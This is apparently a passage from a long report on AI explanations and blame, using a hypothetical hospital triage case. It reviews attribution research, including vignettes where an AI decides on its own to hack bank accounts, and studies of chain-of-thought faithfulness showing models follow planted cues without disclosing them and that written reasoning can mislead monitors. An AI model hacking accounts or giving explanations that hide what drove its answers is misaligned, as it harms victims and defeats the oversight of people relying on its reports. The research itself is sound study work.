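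METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants independent researchers to lead or at least review these investigations. One reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report, demands that investigators get the same access as the NTSB, along with editorial independence. It suggests making this a legal requirement for serious incidents if companies don't agree to it voluntarily.

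## The case for explanations that match how people assign causes

According to a third position, AI explanations should supply the facts that people use to assign cause and blame. Someone with every record from the triage case would still have to decide which entries matter. People usually decide this by asking what each person intended, what they could have foreseen, how much control they had and whether they broke a rule. A list of influential pixels and words leaves all of this out, even if it describes the model perfectly.

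The position draws on research by psychologists and legal theorists into how people pick out the cause of a harm, and on the argument by some computer scientists that AI explanations should follow the way people explain things to each other.

### How people choose among causes

The patient's lung damage had many causes, including the infection, the low-risk rating, the nurse's click and the hospital's decision to let nurses discharge patients. Choosing among them is called cause selection, and *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reviews earlier findings on it.

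The legal theorists Hart and Honoré observed that when a human action and a natural event both contribute to an outcome, people favour the human action as the cause if it was free and deliberate. People would then focus on the nurse's click rather than the infection. In experiments from 2008, Lagnado and Channon found that people rate intentional and foreseeable actions as more causal, and more blameworthy, than unintentional actions or physical events. A court therefore can't expect people to settle the cause from technical facts before they consider the nurse's state of mind, because what the nurse knew and wanted affects what people call a cause.

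People also tend to choose events close to the outcome as its cause, which makes them more likely to choose the nurse's action. But Reuter and colleagues found in 2014 that this tendency almost disappears when the earlier person broke a norm and the later one didn't. If the nurse followed the hospital's procedure and the developer skipped a test it should have run, people may well see the developer's omission as the cause instead, provided they know about the test.

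Alicke's culpable control model, from 2000, holds that people assess blame by how much personal control someone had over the harm. It distinguishes three kinds:

- Volitional behaviour control is whether the person acted freely and on purpose. A nurse with no authority to overrule the rating would have had little of it.
- Causal control is how much the action contributed to the outcome, including how close it came to the outcome and whether it was enough by itself. The nurse had a good deal, as the last person to act before the patient went home.
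- Volitional outcome control is whether the person wanted the outcome and anticipated it. The nurse did neither. The developer didn't want it either, but may have known that the threshold would miss some patients with pneumonia.

Another theory, the Path Model of Blame, puts such questions in order. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) describes the model as follows. People first ask whether someone's action is causally connected to the harm, and assign little or no blame if it isn't. If it is, they ask whether the action was intentional. For an intentional action, they consider the person's reasons. For an unintentional one, they ask whether the person should have prevented the harm and could have done so. Nobody thinks the nurse meant to harm the patient, so the nurse's share of blame would depend on these last two questions. A heat map on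 the nurse's screen might help people judge whether the nurse could have prevented the harm, but it can't establish what the nurse's duties were.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought research of this kind to the attention of computer scientists, most of whom, he wrote, relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and concluded, among other things, that explanations are contrastive. People don't simply ask why something happened, but why it happened instead of something else. The triage case allows many such contrasts, and each calls for different facts:

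| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the system rate me as low risk instead of high risk? | The X-ray looked clear and the note said "no fever" |
| Why did it rate me as low risk, but not the man beside me with the same cough? | His note recorded a temperature of 39°C |
| Why did the nurse accept the rating instead of calling a doctor? | Hospital policy reserved doctors for patients rated high risk |
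| Why did the hospital let nurses discharge patients, instead of requiring a doctor? | It had too few doctors at night |

A heat map helps answer the first question at most, but a patient who wants to know whom to blame is probably asking one of the last two.

Miller also found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes. They select one or two from what may be an infinite number, and cognitive biases influence the selection. He distinguishes causal attribution from causal explanation, which matters here because even a full and accurate list of causes would leave the patient to do the selecting. Miller also argues that statistics don't help much unless a cause accompanies them. For example, telling a patient with pneumonia that only 2 per cent of similar patients have it may be true, but would do little to satisfy them.

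### A formula for degrees of responsibility

Calling something a cause or not a cause is often too crude. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes a way to measure how responsible each cause is. It starts from the familiar test of whether the outcome would have happened anyway. If the outcome would not have happened without the nurse's click, it depended on the click. But this test fails when there are more causes than the outcome needs. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made the difference, so the test implies that nobody's vote caused the victory.

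Chockler and Halpern therefore ask how far the actual situation was from one in which the vote would have made the difference:

$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change for the outcome to depend on this one. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have had to switch sides to make the vote 6–5, so that one more switch would change the winner. So $k$ is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote had actually been 6–5, every vote for the winner would have been decisive, so $k$ would be 0 and each of the six voters would have a degree of 1 (Chockler, 2016, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*).

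The six degrees add up to 6, so unlike Shapley values, they aren't shares of a fixed total. One person's responsibility doesn't have to shrink because someone else was responsible too. That seems right for the triage case, where both the nurse and the hospital may have made a decisive mistake.

Suppose two nurses check every rating, and both accept the one for the patient with pneumonia. If either nurse can send a patient home, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the other's acceptance would have been enough. If both must agree, each has a degree of 1, because either could have kept the patient in hospital. The AI model's inputs, score and heat map would be the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the hospital organised the work.

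The formula can also be applied to the model's inputs, where it shows a difference that Shapley values do not. In the triage model, removing either the X-ray or the note brings the score below the threshold, so each has a degree of 1. The purely additive model described earlier has the same Shapley values, but it would send the patient home with the note alone and keep them in with the X-ray alone. Its decision never depends on the X-ray, so the note has a degree of 1 and the X-ray has a degree of 0.

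Responsibility in this sense does not depend on what anyone knew. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a doctor whose drug kills a patient may have a degree of responsibility of 1, but perhaps deserves no blame if they had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected, given what they believed before acting. In a firing squad of ten, only one marksman has live bullets, and nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

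Suppose the nurse had good reason to believe that 1 in 100 patients rated low risk would come to harm if sent home. Accepting the rating would make the nurse fully responsible in that one case and not at all in the other 99, so the degree of blame would be 0.01. If the hospital had warned that the figure was 1 in 10 for patients with short notes, the degree of blame for accepting such a patient's rating would be 0.1. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care less about what a doctor knew than about what the doctor should have known. Either way, the degree of blame depends on warnings and test reports, which no analysis of the model can recover.

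The formula deliberately leaves out a person's intentions and the alternatives open to them, though Chockler and Halpern accept that moral judgements need both. Its result also depends on which facts someone chooses to include. If a diagram of the triage case included the rating and the nurse but not the staffing decision, the formula would assign no responsibility to the managers who cut staff. According to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), there is not necessarily a "right" model of a situation, and the definition of causation doesn't determine which model is better.

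Chockler reports that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. People apparently hold someone more responsible the closer that person came to deciding the outcome, but this doesn't mean they assign exact fractions such as one sixth. A court could use the formula to check whether it has overlooked someone, but it would be a mistake to present the result as a percentage of the blame.

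### Whom people blamed when an AI hacked a bank

Carro and Lagnado tested how people assign causes when one of the parties is an AI system. In their first experiment, 50 people from the UK and US read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average causality rating of 80.4 and Brown 42.2. They also blamed the AI more (78.4 compared with 45.0) and thought it was better able to foresee the outcome (67.9 compared with 38.1).

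This result fits several theories, because the AI was closest to the harm, broke the law and chose to do so. When participants explained their ratings, 26 per cent of their responses mentioned intention or foreseeability, 20 per cent autonomy and 18 per cent a broken norm. Later experiments changed who did what, with these average causality ratings:

| Story | Human | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
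| Brown asks for money; the AI chooses to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 | Not mentioned |
| Brown orders the hacking; the AI does it | 82.0 | 62.2 | Not mentioned |
| The AI asks for money; Brown chooses to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 | Not mentioned |
| The AI orders the hacking; Brown does it | 84.4 | 56.3 | Not mentioned |
| Brown asks for money; the AI chooses to hack; the developer had not tested it properly | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
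| Brown orders the hacking; the AI does it; the developer had ignored a warning from its tests | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |

In the first two stories, the AI does the same thing and is equally close to the harm. Only Brown's instruction differs, and that reversed the order. In another version, the AI chose the goal as well as the means because it had started to seek influence, but the ratings hardly changed. Participants seem to have cared most about who chose the illegal act.

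An explanation of the AI's inputs could easily miss this. In both stories, it might show that the AI relied on the word "money" and on a description of the bank's security flaws. Readers would need to know what Brown had asked for and what he had left open.

Swapping the roles showed that people judge humans and AI systems differently for the same action. With an explicit order to hack, participants rated the human as more of a cause whether he gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI following an order has little choice, whereas a person can refuse. When the instruction was only to make money, participants rated whoever did the hacking as more of a cause, but they rated a human hacker higher (92.7) than an AI hacker (79.5).

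The nurse is in a similar position to the human who carries out an AI's instruction, since the system recommended sending the patient home and the nurse did it. The high ratings for Brown don't apply directly to the nurse, because he knew he was committing a crime and the nurse thought the patient was well. But following an AI's instruction clearly did little to excuse Brown.

Participants also held the developer highly responsible, although it acted long before the hack. In one story, the developer knew from its tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it hadn't tested the AI adequately. Its average blame ratings were similar, at 77.8 and 82.2. Brown's conduct also differed between these stories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's conduct, but it suggests that a developer can't expect to escape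 blame by not looking for problems.

Carro and Lagnado also report that naming the developer lowered ratings of the user but not of the AI. When Brown, the user, had asked only for money, his causality rating fell from 50.9 to 38.1 and his blame rating from 49.7 to 36.4. Neither rating changed significantly when he had ordered the hacking. If this finding holds, leaving the developer out of an explanation makes the nurse seem more to blame.

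However, the evidence for it is thin. The comparison uses groups recruited for separate experiments, and the change in Brown's ratings did not differ significantly from the change in the AI's. The stories also differed in other ways. In the story with the developer, Brown went shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have raised his ratings if it had any effect. Only the story without the developer mentioned that he wanted the money for a political campaign. The story in the first experiment had neither the campaign nor the developer, and Brown's causality rating was 42.2, only 4 points higher than with the developer. That difference could easily be due to chance.

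In a final experiment, the story described the AI as a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. Brown had again only asked for money, but his causality rating was 25.0, which was 17 points lower than in the first experiment. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility across the components. Multimodal explanations also divide a decision into parts, so listing the X-ray, the note and the recording as separate contributors might make the people involved seem less responsible, even if every number in the list were correct.

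### Crashes, bail and sentencing

In the bank stories, people judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same act, but research on driving found the opposite. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two experiments, with 198 and 317 participants, who read stories about driving mistakes that led to crashes. Some participants read that a human was driving and others that the car drove itself. Participants blamed the automated vehicle more than the human driver for the same mistakes, although the second experiment was inconclusive for simple situations.

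It isn't clear why. These participants thought a machine was more likely to make a mistake, which counts against the idea that people are more disappointed in machines because they expect them to drive better. Franklin and colleagues think people may hold machines to a higher standard, but say they have no data to confirm or refute this.

The same experiments showed that people consider how hard a situation was. In the second experiment, blame averaged about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. In the triage case, people would want to know whether a competent clinician would have found the pneumonia from the same X-ray, note and recording, but a heat map doesn't show how difficult the patient was to diagnose.

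Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha's bail experiments measured several meanings of responsibility separately. About 400 Americans read short accounts based on real defendants. A human or an AI advised a judge on whether to grant bail in one experiment and made the decision in the other. Participants rated the AI and the human about the same on causing the outcome, deserving blame and owing compensation. They rated the human higher on having the task, the authority, the necessary skills and a duty to oversee the result.

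Lima and colleagues think this supports the Path Model of Blame, because participants saw the human and the AI as similarly connected to the outcome and blamed them to a similar degree. That fits the model's first step, but the later steps fit less well. According to the model, people blame someone for an unintended harm based on that person's duty and ability to prevent it. Participants thought the humans had more of both than the AI, so they should have blamed the humans more. Perhaps participants regarded a bail decision as intentional, in which case, under the model, their blame would depend on the reasons for the decision instead.

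Participants agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify the decision, and they expected this of humans and AI alike. This is good evidence that people want reasons, but it doesn't show what kind they want. Participants also didn't rate the judge who followed the advice or the company that built the AI, so the experiments can't show how people would divide blame between a nurse, a hospital and a developer.

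Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, did ask about a human and an AI working on the same case. Their 300 participants each read one of three accounts of a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating information. They then rated the responsibility of the human reviewer and the AI from 1 to 7:

| What the AI did | What the reviewer did | Reviewer's rating | AI's rating |
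|---|---|---|---|
| Searched and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Made a recommendation and gave reasons | Could check the evidence and revise or reject it | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Mainly checked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The differences are large, but three things changed at once: what the AI did, the reviewer's authority, and the reviewer's opportunity to step in. Liu and Li say they can't separate these effects. They also can't say much about why the ratings changed. Participants who felt that the reviewer had more control held the reviewer more responsible, but the accounts had already described how much control the reviewer had, so participants may just have been repeating what they had read. The analysis is also missing 18 of the original 318 records, and the researchers don't know which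 groups these came from or exactly why they are missing.

Even so, the experiment suggests that much could depend on how the nurse's role is described. Formally, the nurse could check the evidence and reject the rating, like the reviewer in the second account. But the nurse had four seconds to decide and the X-ray had not yet loaded, so the nurse's position was closer to that of the reviewer in the third. The hospital's lawyer would presumably emphasize the nurse's power to reject the rating, while the nurse's lawyer would emphasize the lack of time and evidence.

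### People explain machines by their purposes

People readily explain what a machine does by what they think it is trying to achieve, which is another reason to think that lists of inputs don't match how people explain things. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to explain the actions of a car in short animated videos. Half were given instructions that called it a self-driving car. Another 382 people then rated the explanations.

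The writers had to answer in several ways. For a video in which the car stops at a crossing, they might give a purpose (it stopped to let pedestrians cross), a mechanism (pedestrians influenced it to stop) or a counterfactual (it would not have stopped if the crossing had been empty). Even when the instructions asked only for a description, 38 per cent of the answers included a purpose.

The more a reader thought an explanation referred to the car's goals or intentions, the better they rated its quality. This perception predicted both quality and trust ratings better than any other feature the researchers measured, whether the writer had been explaining a human driver or a self-driving car. But readers liked explanations just as much when writers were asked for a mechanism as when they were asked for a purpose, so the result doesn't show that developers should replace mechanistic explanations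 with ones about purpose. Most explanations contained more than one type, which may be what people find natural.

Readers liked the counterfactual explanations least. This is compatible with Miller's claim that explanations are contrastive, because the instruction for purposes also called for a contrast, namely why the car had acted as it did "over different actions to reach its goal". The counterfactuals in this experiment changed the car's surroundings. In earlier research on simpler systems, such as one that judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, people had preferred counterfactuals. The Court of Justice suggested stating how different data would have changed a credit score, which may be closer to the alcohol example than to a car in traffic.

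Gyevnar and colleagues point out that SHAP, a widely used tool based on Shapley values, has no straightforward way to explain decisions in terms of purpose. In the triage case, it isn't obvious whose purpose the software should report. "The system rated you as low risk to keep a bed free" might satisfy a reader, but the network only calculated a score, and whoever chose the threshold had the aim of keeping beds free. An explanation that attributed this purpose to the AI would sound natural but identify the wrong party.

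The experiment also measured satisfaction and trust, not blame. People wrote the explanations after watching a video, without knowing how a car's software had made its decision, so the high ratings are evidence of what people find plausible but not of whether such explanations are faithful.

### The facts missing from the triage attributions

The triage system's attributions divide the rise in the score between the X-ray and the note. To judge who was responsible, people would also want to know about the following:

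| What people consider | What the attributions leave out |
|---|---|
| Control | Whether the nurse could overrule the rating, and how much time they had |
| Foreseeability | What the developer's tests had shown about short notes, and whom it had told |
| Norms | Whether the procedure required a temperature reading before discharge |
| Intention | Who chose the threshold, and what they hoped to achieve with it |
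| Difficulty | Whether a competent clinician would have found the pneumonia |
| Effect on the harm | Whether treatment that night would have prevented the lung damage |

Every attribution method explains the rating, so people might overlook whether the rating affected the harm. The patient is suing over damaged lungs. If the damage was already unavoidable when the patient arrived, then the rating, the click and the threshold did not cause it, however badly everyone behaved. Only medical evidence can show whether the damage was still avoidable at that point.

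Almost all of these facts would come from logs, test reports, procedures and interviews, so this position depends heavily on the record-keeping that critics of explanations recommend. It differs from theirs in what should happen to the records. Someone has to select the relevant facts and connect them in a form that people can use. For the patient, the result might be:

> The system rated you as low risk because your X-ray looked clear and the nurse had written "no fever". Nobody had recorded your temperature, although our procedure requires it. The nurse could have overruled the rating, but had forty patients waiting. The company that built the system knew from its tests that the system often missed pneumonia when notes were short, and had not told us. If the nurse had kept you here, a doctor would have seen you within two hours.

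Input attribution supports only the first sentence. The rest covers the broken rule, the nurse's control, the developer's knowledge and what would otherwise have happened. The text could appear beside the marked X-ray, but the picture would add little to most of it.

The hospital wrote this account, though, and its choice of facts reflects that. It mentions forty waiting patients but not who cut the staff, and it ends the developer's part with "had not told us". Whoever writes an explanation decides what it contains, and that objection is even stronger here because this kind of explanation is meant to select facts. A court or regulator could limit the problem by fixing the questions in advance and having the nurse, the hospital and the developer each answer them.

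These experiments also don't show that such an account would help people judge responsibility better. Only Gyevnar and colleagues had people rate different explanations of the same behaviour, and they didn't measure blame. The other experiments changed what happened in a story, or who did it.

### Whether matching intuition would copy its biases

If explanations follow the way people assign causes, they may also reproduce people's mistakes. Miller writes that biases influence which causes people select. In the experiments, people judged the same act differently depending on whether a human or an AI did it, and saw a user as less of a cause when the story divided the AI into two parts. Participants who considered bail decisions blamed an AI as much as a human, although penalizing an AI would be meaningless. An explanation designed to feel natural could encourage these judgments, for example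 by describing the triage system as a colleague who had reasons for its opinion.

Supporters can reply that giving people the facts they look for doesn't require accepting the conclusions they draw. A reader who learns that the nurse had forty patients waiting can still decide that this was no excuse. Leaving such facts out wouldn't make the reader neutral. Gyevnar's participants supplied purposes even when asked only for a description, and someone who hears only that the nurse accepted a wrong rating will probably form an opinion about the nurse's carefulness anyway. Carro and Lagnado note that court decisions on legal causation also often rest on the same common-sense principles.

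It is also hard to say which of these patterns are biases, because an experiment can show that people treat two cases differently but not whether they should. Moral philosophy treats knowledge and control as conditions for blame, so considering them may not be a bias. There may be a good reason to judge a human who follows an order to hack a bank more harshly than an AI that does so, if the human was better able to refuse. It is harder to justify thinking less of Brown's contribution just because the story described the AI as two components.

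The reply works for facts, but less well for choosing which causes to mention. If a developer trained software to give whichever one or two causes readers found most satisfying, it would probably name the nurse often, because the nurse acted last and deliberately. It would rarely name the people who chose the threshold or cut the staff, and so would automate the moral crumple zone. A safer design would answer the same questions about every party, even if the patient first saw only a short version. The full version would be longer than people normally want, but a court has time to read it.

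A hospital could also test its explanations for bias by swapping the AI system for a doctor. One group of volunteers would read that an AI system had rated the patient as low risk, and another that an experienced doctor had done so over the phone. The nurse would have the same information, time and authority in both versions. If the groups blamed the nurse differently, the hospital would know that the source of the advice was influencing them, but it would still have to decide whether the source should affect how much blame the nurse gets.

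## Do the explanations report what actually caused the decision?

Suppose the triage system's written explanation for its low-risk rating is that the cough sounded mild and dry. An auditor removes the cough recording, runs the model again and gets the same score, 0.80. The recording had no effect on the rating, so the explanation is false, even if it sounds sensible to a nurse.

All three positions depend on how often explanations are faithful to what caused the decision. If they usually are, patients and courts can use them to contest decisions, but if they often aren't, critics have a good case for relying on records and tests. An account of who was to blame would also go wrong if it began with a false statement about the rating. To test faithfulness, researchers change something whose effect they can measure, then compare that effect with the explanation.

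### Deleting the evidence

The deletion test removes the evidence cited in an explanation and measures how much the output changes. The cough recording is an unusually clear case because adding it never changed the score, whichever other inputs the model had. Deleting one input often isn't enough. If the nurse had also typed "mild cough" in the note, the model might have got the same information from either source. Removing only the recording would then leave the score unchanged even if the model had used it, so the auditor would have to remove both.

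The test also has to match the explanation's claim. Removing the X-ray lowers the score to 0.40, so the X-ray mattered, but the model might have relied on a corner label that identifies the X-ray machine rather than on the lungs. To test the sentence "the lungs appear clear", the auditor would have to change how the lungs look and leave the rest of the image alone.

Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, ran the test on a large scale. They used editing software to remove one object, such as a backpack, from a photograph, and made about 5,300 pairs of original and edited images from some 3,400 photographs. They then asked eight open vision-language models the same question about both versions and measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers moved:

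$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left|p_k - p'_k\right|$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of answer $k$ with the original photograph and $p'_k$ is its probability with the edited one. If "yes" falls from 80 to 40 per cent and "no" rises from 20 to 60, the shift is 0.40. Faithful explanations should tend to mention objects that cause large shifts and leave out objects that cause small ones. The team calculated the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentioned the object. A correlation of 0 would mean that explanations showed no tendency to mention the objects with larger effects.

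| Task | Answer first, then reason | Reason first, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about a photograph | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Judge whether a photograph supports a sentence | 0.26 | 0.13 |

These averages are low. Even at 0.30, whether an explanation mentions an object accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in how much the object mattered.

Reasons written after the answer did better, even though only a reason written first can influence the answer. Part of the gap may come from noise. To check for this, the team had the software redraw 500 photographs without removing anything. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, still changed its answer on 8.0 per cent of them when it reasoned first, compared with 13.8 per cent when an object was removed. When it answered first, the figures were 3.6 and 9.4 per cent. Such random changes would lower the correlation no matter how accurate the reasons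 were.

Menzat and colleagues also show that a faithfulness score can easily mislead. In a simpler version of the test, an explanation fails only if removing an object changes the model's top answer and the explanation doesn't mention that object. Average scores ranged from 90 to 95 per cent. But if only 9.4 per cent of answers change, a model that never mentioned any removed object would still score 90.6 per cent.

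### Scrambling the model's weights

An older test checks whether a heat map depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones. They did this for the whole network at once, one layer after another, and for single layers while keeping the rest. If the heat map for the same image hardly changes, it can't be showing what the model learned.

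One example is a model that calculates $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ show how sensitive the output is to each input, so they are also the explanation, and changing the weights must change the explanation. A second test trains the same network on data with shuffled labels and checks whether its heat maps differ from those of the network trained on the correct labels.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the methods Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were largely independent of the model's weights and training data, although they had done well on other measures. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the test for dependence on the weights varies with the task. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and one model was trained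 to identify the shape and another the digit. Guided Backpropagation then marked the object that determined the label, and passed the test.

If the developer scrambled the triage model's weights and the map still outlined the lungs, the hospital would have good reason to stop showing the map, at least until someone had tried a task like the one with two objects. If the map did change, that would show only that it depends on the model. It could still mark the wrong region, and the test can't show whether the X-ray mattered more than the note.

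### Planting a cue

When researchers don't know what caused a model's answer, they can introduce a cause themselves. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a hint in the text or a mark on the image. If the model switches to that answer, the cue very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested 12 vision-language models this way. One set of 100 questions asked which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. The text cues included a hint and asterisks around one answer. The image cues included a hint written on the photograph and a thicker box around one object. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning mentioned the cues far more often than the other models, which effectively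 never did. But the reasoning models mentioned image cues less often than text cues, and hardly ever mentioned the thickness of the box.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. They compared two biases that models had learned in training. The models relied partly on the background to classify birds as water birds or land birds, and their explanations mentioned this in 41 to 94 per cent of the relevant cases, depending on the model. The other task was to judge whether celebrities had blond hair, where the person's gender can act as a shortcut. There, the explanations mentioned relying on gender in 0 to 1 per cent of the relevant cases.

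The comparison is hard to interpret because gender had a much smaller effect than background. A misleading background lowered accuracy by 7 to 64 percentage points, while a misleading gender lowered it by at most 10 points and made one model slightly more accurate. For some models, there may have been little gender influence for the explanations to mention. If the suspicion is right, though, explanations would be least likely to mention the improper factors that a court or regulator most needs to know about, such as a patient's sex or accent affecting a triage model's ratings.

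A model can also disclose one cue in its explanation and leave out another. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) gave a small version of Qwen2.5-VL pictures of coloured polygons and asked, for example, what colour the eight-sided one was. They used 50 pictures for which the model answered correctly without any cue.

| Misleading cues | Model chose the suggested wrong answer | It did so without mentioning any cue |
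|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks on the image and a hint in the text | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

An auditor who counted only the unacknowledged errors would conclude that adding the second cue had made the model much better, even though it now got almost every question wrong. The explanations had become more open, but mainly about the text. Of the 49 wrong answers, 35 came with explanations that mentioned only the text hint, and eight came with explanations that mentioned the marks on the image. Similarly, in the triage case, an explanation could cite the nurse's note but leave out a stray label on the X-ray.

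Results differed a lot between models. Qwen3.5-9B followed the image marks in only 8 of 48 pictures and mentioned them in 6 of those. In small tests of newer closed models with both cues, GPT-6 Luna followed them on 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity and never mentioned them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon questions and mentioned them every time. We can't rank the models from these figures because the tasks and procedures differed, but they show that a hospital can't assume a recent model discloses the cues it follows.

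Asking a model to disclose what influenced its answer doesn't reliably make it do so. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL to state its evidence and acknowledge any cues, unacknowledged errors on 40 polygon pictures fell from 6 to 0, while total errors stayed at 39. They count this as a failure because the model was no better at resisting the cues. It would still be progress for accountability, since a nurse who reads that a rating relied on a stray mark can ignore the rating. But on 65 recoloured photographs, the same instruction increased unacknowledged errors from about 46 to 60.

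A hospital usually won't know which cue to look for, so it will ask more generally whether a rating came from the image or the text. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reader could tell from a model's written reasoning. They gave four models maths problems that appeared only in an image, and added a misleading line of text, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had indicated the answer was B. A separate AI model then read the written reasoning. In one version they told it that there might be a hint, and in the other they asked it to judge whether the text or the image had driven the answer.

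For the two models trained to reason step by step, the second task was harder. They often mentioned the hint, but they worked it into long, fluent reasoning that looked like a careful reading of the diagram. The two models without such training mentioned the hint less, but their shorter reasoning often visibly contradicted the diagram, which made their reliance on the hint easier to detect. Four models from one developer are a small sample, but longer reasoning evidently isn't a reliable sign that a model looked at the diagram.

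### Comparing the inputs behind the answer and the reason

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) used a method that doesn't need a planted cue. They calculated Shapley values for every word and image patch, once for the model's answer and once for its written explanation, and compared the two patterns. Their score is 1 if the same inputs drove both in the same proportions, 0 if the patterns are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

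Parcalabescu and Frank tested four models from 2023 and 2024. On a standard set of questions about photographs, text accounted for 85 to 97 per cent of the contributions to the answers. When the models wrote explanations, the share of text fell by 1 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model and task, and the image contributed more. On multiple-choice tasks, three of the four models had negative scores. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why models that can answer without relying much on the image rely on it more when explaining their answers.

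The shift towards the image may be partly harmless, since a model has to consult a picture to describe it, and we should expect some shift even when the explanation is faithful. But we would also see a shift if a triage system took its rating from the nurse's note and then looked at the X-ray for something to write. We can't tell these cases apart from the score, so Parcalabescu and Frank say that it measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness.

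They also ran several tests that edit the input or the reasoning. On questions with free-form answers, models tended to score either 0 or 100 per cent for self-consistency, so a developer who could choose the test could largely determine the score. One difficulty with these tests is deciding whether a reworded answer still means the same thing.

### Reasons that drive the answer but don't match the evidence

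A written reason can influence a decision and still be wrong about the evidence. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions about where things are in an image. It kept a model's written reasoning about how the objects were arranged, removed the conclusion, and swapped the image for a matching one with a different correct answer. In seven models, the swap had an effect of 2.0 to 8.9 points on a scale where 100 means that the answer follows the image, so the new image had little influence on the answers.

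This reasoning is faithful in one sense, because it determined the answer. But if the model had written "no shadow on the left lung" by mistake, the rating would have relied on that mistake, and the nurse would have seen a reason that matched the decision but not the image. The newest closed models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, do better, because they followed the swapped image even when it contradicted what they had written.

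Image crops in a model's reasoning don't necessarily show what caused its answer. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* altered the text steps and the image steps separately, measured how much the answer changed, and concluded that the image steps were not faithful. It attributed this to training that rewards a model for including visual evidence without checking whether the evidence is correct.

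Explanations from audio models seem to have the same problem. Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested two models that answer questions about recordings, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*. When they cut the written reasoning short, added mistakes to it or replaced it with meaningless text, the answers often changed, so the reasoning did influence the answers. Then they replaced whole recordings with silence. Another AI model rated how similar the new reasoning was to the original, from 1 for contradictory to 5 for identical in meaning. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 3.65 on one set of questions, so its reasoning stayed much the same without the recording. Qwen2.5-Omni more often responded that nothing was audible.

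Mousavi and colleagues also planted a cue by adding a voice that repeated a wrong answer. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy at recognising animals fell from about 75 to 25 per cent. This suggests a risk for the triage system, since someone in the waiting room might say "it's only a cold" during the cough recording. The researchers don't report how often the models' reasoning mentioned the voice, so we can't compare this with the disclosure rates for images.

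### When the heat map and the sentence agree

A heat map over the lungs beside a sentence about clear lungs looks like two witnesses telling the same story. How much the agreement is worth depends on how often the two would agree if the story were false:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{agree})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{agree})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{false})}$$

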